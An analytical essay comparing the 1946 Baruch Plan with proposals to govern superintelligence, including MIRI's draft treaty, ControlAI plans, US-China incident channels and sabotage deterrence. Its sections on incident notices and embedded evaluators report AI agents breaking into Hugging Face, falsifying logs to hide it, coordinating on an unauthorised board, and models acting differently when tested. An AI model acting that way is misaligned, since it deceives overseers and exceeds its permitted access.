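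In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", the chips, techniques and current models that armies have already used in Ukraine and in the fighting between the United States and Iran. They argue that a country could safely renounce superintelligence by itself, because nobody would be able to control it, but that renouncing the precursors by itself would be unilateral disarmament. Baruch used nearly the same phrase in October 1946 about giving up the bomb first. The old dispute over the order of disarmament therefore remains, but it now concerns the precursors rather than superintelligence itself.

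The proposed agreement would take effect only after a critical mass of countries had joined, so that no country would be bound alone. The proposal does not specify how many countries that is or which ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, shows the risk of such a condition. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. A critical mass for AI would also have to include the United States and China, so either could keep the agreement from taking effect.

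MIRI's draft treaty would require different concessions from the United States and China. The United States would give up only part of its lead, although Scher and colleagues say the draft gives it up. They estimate that lead at about six months over the nearest Chinese company. The draft lets the owners of existing models keep using them and gives no government access to a model trained in another country. American companies would therefore keep whatever advantage they had when the treaty began, and Chinese companies could not train models to match them. China would have to accept second place, which several critics of Plan A doubt it would do.

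The United States would make its largest concession on chips. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years, whereas the draft presumes that the treaty's staff will approve chip sales between members. China would get supervised access to hardware it cannot now buy freely. Sales of chipmaking machines, however, would need both governments' consent.

Either government could also break the agreement quickly, since the chips would still exist. At the speeds the draft assumes, a licensed data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the forbidden threshold in under three hours, though building a superintelligence would presumably take far more computing than that. By comparison, the consultants of 1946 thought there would be about a year's warning, because a government that seized a plant would need that long to make a bomb. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which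 might lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but decided that the chips were too useful and that monitoring would be good enough.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. A great power that had decided to race seems unlikely to do this. The commentary mentions stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or placing important data centres in third countries. The draft includes neither, while AI 2040 adopts something close to the data centre proposal.

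An appendix sketches how governments might reach the treaty in steps. They would begin by promising not to use AI for a first strike on power grids, banks and hospitals, and by counting their chips. Next they would file confidential annual reports and give advance notice of large training projects, then negotiate limits and hold trial inspections, and finally adopt the treaty. As in 1946, nobody has written down what must happen before the parties move from one stage to the next. Delay also makes control harder in a way it did not with uranium, because better training methods make ever smaller clusters a concern.

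MIRI itself seems undecided about smaller steps that would leave research running for now. A version of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries a note on such steps. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises governments against them, on the grounds that the danger is unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late.

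### A council of two

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the treaty and the Council could invite them to its debates, but they would have no vote unless it admitted them as members. Without a vote, they would have less say than Canada had in 1946. Taiwan, where one company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, would not have to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

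The rules produce very different results depending on what the two governments disagree about.

| Decision | Who decides | If Washington and Beijing disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Medium-sized training run** | Inspectors from both countries | It does not start |
| **Order to pause a run in progress** | Technical body, subject to either's veto | It continues |
| **Emergency change to a limit** | Head of the technical body, for 30 days; then the Council | The old limit returns |
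| **Short-notice inspection of a suspected site** | Council | No inspection |
| **Finding of a violation, and penalties** | Council | No finding |
| **Military or cyber attack on a forbidden project** | Any member with credible evidence; the Council reviews it afterwards | The attack may go ahead, and the Council reaches no verdict |

In routine decisions, either government can stop the other's companies from training, and a government accused of breaking the treaty can block the inquiry. For example, if American intelligence suspected a secret data centre in Sichuan, Chinese officials would have to agree before inspectors could visit it. The inspectors would then have access within 24 hours, but China would also have to approve each inspector, and the treaty allows only 20 such visits a year in any country.

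The draft takes these visits from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote against it. Even Molotov conceded in December 1946 that no great power should be able to veto an inspection, so on this point the draft protects the accused more than the Soviet Union asked for. The UN Charter makes parties to a dispute abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but the draft does not make an accused Council member abstain.

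Scher and colleagues probably accept this because they do not expect the Council to do the enforcing. If an inspection were refused, the Americans would have their own intelligence and an obvious reason for suspicion, and the draft would let them act. Under the draft, members should normally try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first. If those failed or time was short, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the site.

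An attacking member would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians, take no territory and stop once the threat had ended. All members would agree beforehand not to treat a "measured" attack as aggression or retaliate for it. The Council could later rule that an attack was unnecessary or excessive, but an attacker on the Council could block the ruling.

This is roughly the position Wallace took on the veto in 1946, but the promise not to retaliate is new. Under that promise, China would agree in advance to tolerate an American air strike on its soil if the strike was measured, but nobody would be able to settle whether it was.

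Acheson's objection that punishing a great power means war also still stands. The commentary's examples of enforcement are the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the computer sabotage of Iran's uranium plants around 2010, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, all against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

MIRI's best reply is that rival governments would share a motive to stop superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of the four drafters, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it with past alliances between former enemies facing an urgent common threat. If Chinese leaders believed that a superintelligence would kill everybody, they would want a rogue project in their own country stopped almost as much as the Americans would. Soviet leaders had no such reason to want their own bomb stopped, because it threatened other people.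 But a government that shared this belief about superintelligence would be unlikely to start such a project. The strikes are meant for governments that do not share it, and those governments would see an attack on their data centres as an attack on them.

### ControlAI's call for a prohibition

In "We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence", a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti argues that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then organise an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". He thinks inspectors could enforce it because advanced AI needs a huge, visible industry in which one Taiwanese manufacturer makes nearly all the best chips and one Dutch company makes the machines that produce them. Members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders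 who tried to build superintelligence.

Miotti does not propose voting rules, inspection powers or limits on training. That is reasonable in a magazine essay, but it means nobody can yet test his treaty as they can test MIRI's. Leahy and Alfour go further on punishment. They would allow sanctions, tariffs or embargoes on countries that automate too much of their economy or put general-purpose AI in command of their forces, and they recognise a right of self-defence against a country that pursues superintelligence. Their list of offences resembles Baruch's but is less precise, and governments would argue about how much automation is too much.

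Miotti also relies too heavily on the nuclear record. He answers doubts about political feasibility by saying that people once doubted non-proliferation too, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But four countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty now have nuclear weapons. The world has survived their spread to those countries, but by his own account it would not survive a single superintelligence.

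In July, *Persuasion* published a response to such proposals by a writer with decades of experience in computing, who calls them "unrealistic and ineffectual". He disputes the assumptions that anyone can measure intelligence and compare machines with people, that AI could improve itself without limit, and that it would develop goals of its own. He also argues that a ban would lead to deaths, because systems that might help someone design a virus might also help design a vaccine against it. He proposes that independent experts test and approve the more powerful systems, as governments do with aircraft.

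The point about measurement would not matter under MIRI's draft treaty, because inspectors would count chips and operations rather than decide how intelligent a system was. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. On self-improvement, most processes do level off eventually, but AI could level off far above human ability and still be dangerous.

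His argument about lost benefits is better. The draft exempts medical and other specialised AI, and its officials could allow larger training runs for such purposes. But it would hold general-purpose systems at roughly their level in 2025, or whenever it took effect, possibly for decades. Some of the vaccines and materials that more capable systems might have produced would come later or never. Whether this is worth it depends on how likely disaster is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify these losses, but many people who put the chance near zero would reasonably refuse to accept them.

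Other critics accept the danger but doubt the proposed solutions. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to such AI. It suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel", to separate military from civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe found that separation hardest to make for technologies in wide use. MIRI's draft does not rely on it, because its training limits apply to both military and civilian uses.

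Another objection is that countries outside the ban would overtake those inside it. MIRI replies that a coalition does not need every country to join if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to rented computing. That is persuasive for most countries, but much less so if China stays out, because Chinese companies are developing their own chips.

### One laboratory for the dangerous work

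Before ControlAI campaigned for a plain ban, its founder, Andrea Miotti, helped design a plan closer to the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme. In October 2023 he, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at every mental task. MAGIC would have been the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would have banned such work everywhere else and shared the benefits. The three set aside the question of whether governments would agree.

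ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) blames the Baruch Plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, a sacrifice it calls "largely symbolic" in arms control. But the plan asked Moscow to accept a uranium survey and foreign-run mines, which seem more than symbolic. The paper recommends building trust through outside audits, common technical standards and shared code repositories.

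That autumn ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan in phases. Governments would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. During that time they would set up international institutions, including a joint laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), which would do advanced work forbidden to everyone else. One reader described the plan as a Manhattan Project for intelligence with a ban on competitors. Another reader suggested that companies might accept GUARD more readily if it sold shares and subscriptions. This would also have given its owners a reason to hurry.

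A joint laboratory would make cheating elsewhere easier to recognise, as the Atomic Development Authority's monopoly on uranium was meant to do. But scientists from every member country would learn the best methods in the world and could take them home if the arrangement collapsed, as Soviet engineers could have done after working at the Authority. A spy who copied the weights would also have the finished model.

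The order of concessions would be worse than under a ban, because American companies would have to contribute most of the knowledge and many of the best people before the laboratory had produced anything. A ban would at least let them keep their discoveries to themselves.

Control of the laboratory would be the hardest problem. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have run mines and reactors, and governments could have argued over its board for years without anyone gaining much power. A successful AI laboratory would own the most powerful technology in the world. If its board decided by majority vote, China would be in Gromyko's position, outvoted on something its survival might depend on. If the United States and China each had a veto, either could block the work, and might be tempted to do so while secretly pursuing its own project.

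Scher and colleagues defend their ban against the charge that it would help authoritarian governments. They argue that, on the present course, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. A joint laboratory would reduce that danger only if its board were much harder to capture than a company's.

ControlAI has since replaced the joint laboratory with a simpler demand. Miotti's essay and Leahy and Alfour's article call on governments to prohibit superintelligence and monitor what leads to it, and neither mentions a shared project. Miotti sees no prospect of a technical way for people to stay in control of such a system, an objection that would apply to GUARD as much as to any company. Leahy and Alfour complain that American companies hand strategic assets to rivals by publishing their techniques, whereas the 2024 proposal included shared code.

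MIRI's draft keeps the joint laboratory as a possible step after the ban. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution among the conditions that might justify lifting the ban. A joint laboratory makes more sense at that stage, because governments would by then have years of experience with each other's inspectors. Leaving it until then also postpones the question of who would control it.

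### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after the 1946 plan, in July 2024. He says it has ten member organisations and more than 40 advisers, and has raised $60,000. He also lists well-known people who have praised the Baruch Plan as a model, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, but makes clear that they are not members.

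The coalition wants the United States and China to lead a treaty that would prevent both superintelligence and a global dictatorship. Guerreschi believes that this depends on Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, and he concentrates on Trump because Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI. In a memo of more than 350 pages, the coalition profiles people who might influence Trump, including J. D. Vance, Steve Bannon and Pope Leo XIV. It hopes to persuade them to pitch the treaty to him as "The Deal of the Century". Guerreschi notes that Baruch presented his plan on the day Trump was born.

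The record of 1946 gives little support to this strategy. Truman's public endorsement of the Baruch Plan left Baruch less room to bargain. Xi's statements are also weaker evidence than Guerreschi thinks, because a government can call for control without giving anything up until someone asks it to admit inspectors. Molotov called for general disarmament at the United Nations in October 1946 while his government was racing to build a bomb.

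Guerreschi says that the coalition will succeed where Baruch failed by using "a more effective treaty-making model". The coalition took this model from the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787. Delegates drafted a complete text, which took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, so no single state had the veto that the Soviet Union had in the Security Council. For most countries this might well work better than negotiating by unanimity. But the nine states could bind only themselves, and Rhode Island stayed out until 1790. The other states could manage without it for a while, but an AI treaty would need both the United States and China, and either could refuse to join under any ratification rule.

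## Arrangements without a control authority: incident notices, outside evaluators and threats of sabotage

Plan A, MIRI's draft treaty and the joint laboratory all require the United States and China to sign a major agreement. Meanwhile, the two governments and the leading AI companies have started taking steps that don't require a treaty, such as warning each other about accidents, promising to keep people in charge of weapons, and letting outsiders test new models. Mutual sabotage, which three well-known Americans proposed in 2025, would not require any agreement.

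| Arrangement | Dispute of 1946 it avoids | Protection it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | Inspection: each government chooses what to report | Any means of finding what the other side hides |
| **Human control of weapons** | Order of concessions: both make the same promise at once | Any check that the other side keeps it |
| **Evaluators inside companies** | Foreign inspectors: the company invites the testers | Assurance for the rival government |
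| **Threat of sabotage** | Veto: nobody votes before acting | An agreed finding that somebody has cheated |

### The September agreement

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials from the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI shortly before the visit, although Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

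Both governments announced the results on 26 September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same terms in *Urgent* (2026) but called the subject artificial intelligence. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

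The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Trump uses the term for all AI, including today's chatbots, whereas MIRI and the AI Futures Project use it for something nobody has built yet. A dialogue on "super intelligence" is therefore not a negotiation about the technology these two groups want to ban or postpone.

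Neither government defined what counts as an incident, and the Americans ruled out going much further. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The agreement also left out American export controls on AI chips. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies had been renting abroad the computing power they could not buy. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* notes that Beijing's official account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chip controls.

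The September agreement was possible because it left chips out, but the more ambitious plans, Plan A and MIRI's draft, both rely on counting them. For now the United States uses its control of chips to stay ahead, much as it kept making and testing atomic bombs in 1946 while its delegates discussed giving them up.

### Did the November exchange happen?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

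Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". This was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any, but he gave no details of the guardrails and no timetable for negotiating them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

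Press accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods, or a working incident channel, so it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place, unless the presidents' conversation counts. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident notice would require

The US and Chinese governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to them, says Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an article from the US government's international broadcaster, VOA. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

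Triolo's example of a trigger is an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) breaking into computers in the other country. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

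Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A channel reserved for incidents that serious might go unused for years. Reporting every break-in might produce messages each week, which would be more useful because officials would learn how the other side works before a crisis.

But every notice reveals some sensitive information. An American official who explained exactly how an agent had escaped would also be describing what an unreleased model could do and where a company's defences were weak. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two governments protect such information. Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off applies here too, except that the government sending the notice decides how much to reveal. Governments can accept the channel because they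 have this control, but it also means the channel will not catch a government that cheats.

Embarrassment alone can keep a government from reporting an accident. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. It admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months of the explosion, governments had negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Sweden could work out where the radiation had come from, but the victim of an intrusion by an AI agent may detect it without knowing who was running the agent.

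### Red lines without inspectors

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for limiting military AI. Both had taken part in a series of unofficial talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes three kinds of safeguard:

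- **Red lines around nuclear command.** AI would never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack the systems that control them. Jiang would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.
- **Human control.** Only people could order an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants both governments to define "meaningful human control" in the same way, so that they can't use the same words for different degrees of automation.
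- **A military hotline for AI incidents.** One government could tell the other that a strange operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The proposals do not include an inspection body, and neither government has endorsed them in public. They build on a November 2024 statement in which Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the American president, said people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

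After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached a broader agreement that AI should not launch any major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* observes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

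Monitoring would be very hard because it would have to cover a procedure inside a command centre. Suppose a program picks forty targets and an officer has twenty seconds to press "approve". The officer is involved, but perhaps without enough time to judge the targets. To check this, a foreign inspector would have to sit beside the officer during a war.

Gromyko's draft convention of June 1946 also offered a promise without inspectors, and the Americans refused it because it required them to scrap their bombs first. The present promise doesn't require anyone to scrap anything. Governments may also largely keep the nuclear part of it without outside enforcement, because none of them wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf.

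That reason is weaker for cyberattacks and ordinary combat, where the faster side has an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its opponents. American officers presumably want the same. A commander who believes the enemy has removed its human reviewers can't verify this, but he will be tempted to remove his own.

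Delay is also a problem for the hotline. The security experts imagine a president with minutes to decide whether a cyberattack was deliberate. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in February 2023. In her account, no Chinese official wants to speak to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Better equipment wouldn't fix that, but the leaders could help by authorising junior officers in advance to send a few agreed messages, such as "this was not ordered".

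### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves. He called for companies to embed outside evaluators in their organisations, for the industry to coordinate the pace of its progress, and for governments to cooperate globally.

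Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk, who owns a third AI company, had posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive, implying a few days later that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

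On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. According to press reports, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who visits a company is also a weaker check than an evaluator who works there.

Amodei's second step has drawn mostly praise. One reason to expect difficulty is that American courts may treat rivals who agree to hold back their products as a cartel under competition law. Companies would probably need the government's approval to set a common pace. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing is the nearest thing to the third step, although Kratsios's statement shows that the administration conceives of it narrowly.

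The Hugging Face attack illustrates the case for having evaluators on the premises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an investigation on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in. It found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. An evaluator with access during the exercise might have noticed the board before the agents reached another company.

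Lilienthal's consultants expected that good physicists would not want to be inspectors, because the work was dreary and taught them nothing. AI evaluation doesn't have that problem, because testers see the newest systems before anyone else and finding out what a model can do is itself research. But some systems may behave differently once they recognise that they are being tested, a difficulty that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, raises in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

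Embedded evaluators avoid the inspection dispute because the company chooses whom to admit, usually people from its own country who are under contract and bound to confidentiality. For the same reason, they reassure only those who already trust them. A Chinese official has little reason to believe an American tester's verdict on an American model, and would have even less if the Pentagon used the model. The arrangement also doesn't cover companies that decline to take part.

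An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability can tell the company, and perhaps the public. But unless the company has agreed in advance to be bound by the result, its managers still decide whether to continue, with a competitor a few months behind them. In Baruch's terms, this is a warning system in which the company under inspection can veto the response.

The second problem may be easier to fix than the first, because a government could require its companies to stop on the basis of an evaluator's findings, as aviation authorities ground aircraft, without another country's consent. Reassuring a rival would require tests that both countries understand and accept. Sheehan argues that specialists from the two countries could work on such tests together without either country accepting limits on its AI. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would have begun that work.

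### Holding rivals back by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that governments will not trust one another and asks what would stop a race anyway. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Schmidt is the former head of Google. Wang then led the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

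A country that built a superintelligence might be able to dominate every other country if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think they have the means. They describe measures that escalate from spying to covert tampering, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally to bombing. In their view, a government that expects this response will not start the race.

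"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the great powers already deter each other from seeking AI dominance through the threat of sabotage. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It suggests that governments could make the standoff more stable by telling each other which projects would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some AI-assisted inspection, so that nobody bombs a harmless project by mistake. AI 2040's compute destruction uses a similar threat, but there the two countries sign an agreement to remain vulnerable.

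The Cold War comparison is misleading in one important respect, because under MAIM states threaten to attack a country that has not attacked anyone, over what it may be about to build. Under mutual assured destruction, they threatened to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for anything else. MAIM is therefore a standing threat of preventive war, even if the first moves are only computer viruses.

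The threat has to pass through several stages to work. The rival must notice the project in time, dare to act, and succeed. As an illustration with invented numbers, say that a country gains 100 if its project finishes undisturbed, loses 30 if a rival wrecks it, and gets nothing if it never starts. Write s for the probability that a rival wrecks it. Racing pays if

100(1 − s) − 30s > 0

which means whenever s is below about 77 per cent. If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of the three stages, s is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, and the country races. To deter it, the rival would need about a 92 per cent chance at every stage.

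Suppose the country also thinks it has an even chance of losing control of what it builds, and counts that as a loss of 100. An undisturbed project is then worth nothing on average, and any risk of sabotage is enough to deter the country. So the threat's power to deter depends less on the quality of the malware than on whether leaders believe that superintelligence is dangerous. Wang wrote in November 2026 that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly superior system, according to VOA. At Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good".

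Critics have focused on the first stage. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals may not be able to tell how close a project is to superintelligence. Satellite photographs can reveal a large data centre but not a better training method, and the same data centre can switch from serving customers to training a superintelligence from one week to the next. Governments that can't tell how close a rival is may strike a harmless project, or wait until the leader is too far ahead to stop.

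*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers this by arguing that AI companies keep secrets badly and that spies can get at their staff and messages. That is probably true today, but it would become less true if governments treated the companies as military targets and guarded them accordingly. The threat of sabotage gives governments a strong reason to do so.

Another objection is that sabotage only delays an AI project. An attacker can ruin chips and cooling systems, but copies of the weights fit on a few disks and the researchers remember what they learned. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered ten years later. Defenders of MAIM can reply that delay is useful and that the attacker can strike again. But each later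 attack would be harder, because the target would be better hidden.

The most serious worry is escalation, because the attacker would be targeting the most valuable project of a country with nuclear weapons. In November Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he holds to that, more of the targets will be on American soil, where an attack would be hardest to overlook. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). The strongest argument for the idea is that verification is not ready and governments do not trust each other, so a crude threat may be better than an open race, but only if the threat is more likely to prevent a race than to start a war.

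MAIM lets each country act alone, so no government can use a Security Council veto to protect a violator. But there is also no treaty to define a violation, so each government acts on its own opinion of another's project.

### Why nobody attacked between 1945 and 1949

The United States could have acted on a similar logic while it was the only country with atomic bombs. General Groves wrote in January 1946 that a truly realistic America would let only firm and trusted allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any other country that tried. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, argued more than once in the following years for threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control, and he expected the threat to be enough. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviet Union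 to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or lose its cities.

Truman's government never adopted any of this. Its atomic stockpile was too small. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Red Army from overrunning much of western Europe.

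The Americans also did not know where to find the reactor that was making plutonium for Stalin's first bomb. Their planners could locate Moscow, but they were working from old maps, captured German aerial photographs and the recollections of returning prisoners of war. An attack that missed the reactor would have started a war without stopping the bomb.

The public was also tired of war. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to roughly 1.5 million two years later, and in January 1946 soldiers overseas demonstrated because they were not going home fast enough. Many officials thought a surprise attack was plainly wrong, and Truman said in a September 1950 broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

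Groves's own estimate that the Soviet Union might need twenty years removed whatever urgency was left.

Three of these obstacles are lower for AI. A saboteur with good malware does not need an arsenal, and a data centre that draws as much power as a city is easier to find than a reactor in the Urals was in 1948. Covert sabotage, at least in its milder forms, would not require mobilising a weary public either. But retaliation is a greater danger now. The United States held back even though the Soviet Union could not drop an atomic bomb on America in those years, whereas China and the United States can now destroy each other's cities.

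The proposals of the 1940s came from the United States, which was ahead and wanted to keep its nuclear monopoly or trade it for a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the country that is behind has the most reason to attack. In practice, this would give the weaker power a veto over the stronger one's best project. American governments have resisted such a veto in every other form.

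### Do small steps lead anywhere?

Optimists argue that governments learn to cooperate through practice. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation. Chan recommends "selective sharing", in which the two sides start by sharing limited information, some of it already public, and then share more. He thinks it matters that the talks are official, because Chinese specialists can't say much until their leaders approve. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for now because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data they would need.

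The Cold War gives this argument some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and banned nuclear tests above ground that summer. But they did not agree to limit long-range missiles until May 1972, almost nine years after the hotline. An equal interval starting in September 2026 would end in the summer of 2035. In the AI Futures Project's scenario without an agreement, AI systems are doing all AI research by 2030.

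A government may also be suspected of preferring talks to an agreement. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan quoted by Head Topics, thinks Xi wanted to use the year's meetings to drag things out. The Soviet government kept building its bomb throughout the talks at the United Nations, and taking part in them did it no harm and made it look reasonable.

In 2026 it is hard to say which side delay favours. The China Daily report cites a Bloomberg estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Truman's cabinet disagreed in much the same way in 1945.

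A small step is more likely to help if it creates something that a treaty would need. The incident channel could do this, because it will not work until each government makes its companies report accidents, and a government that receives such reports will learn far more about its own AI industry. The American chip rule of November might also help, though that is not its purpose, because enforcing it requires records of who rents advanced chips, and inspectors would want the same records. The promise about military AI produces nothing a treaty could use until the two governments define human control.

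Threats of sabotage, by contrast, encourage secrecy. A government that expects an attack will bury its data centres, scatter them and lie about what they do, which makes every plan that depends on counting chips harder to carry out. Such threats would also undermine incident notices, because other governments would have little reason to believe that a break-in was an accident if the government responsible had announced that it might break in on purpose.

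## Where the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI breaks down

In 1946 the United States owned every atomic bomb, and anyone who wanted to build another needed uranium, whereas AI has no single owner and no exact counterpart to uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan lists eleven such differences, seven in the technology and four in the political setting. The study was published in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT was released, so some of the list needs updating.

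| Difference listed in 2021 | Late 2026 | Effect on the disputes of 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies build AI; states built the bomb** | Still true, though Washington controls chip exports | Inspection harder: governments must open property they do not own |
| **AI research is more open** | The best American models are closed; strong Chinese ones are free to download | Order of concessions easier: the leader has less to give up |
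| **AI already has wide economic uses** | Much wider use | Inspection and punishment cost more |
| **AI's dangers are harder to picture** | Experts and officials still disagree about them | All three harder |
| **AI accidents are harder to prevent** | OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety exercise | All three easier, if governments take fright |
| **Outsiders can check nuclear work more easily** | Satellites can see large data centres but not what they compute | Inspection harder |
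| **AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau** | None in sight | Order of concessions harder |
| **No world war has just ended** | Unchanged | All three harder: radical plans get less of a hearing |
| **Nobody has seen AI destroy a city** | Unchanged | All three harder |
| **The great powers' interests conflict less** | Rivalry over chips has grown, but Trump and Xi keep meeting | Slightly easier |
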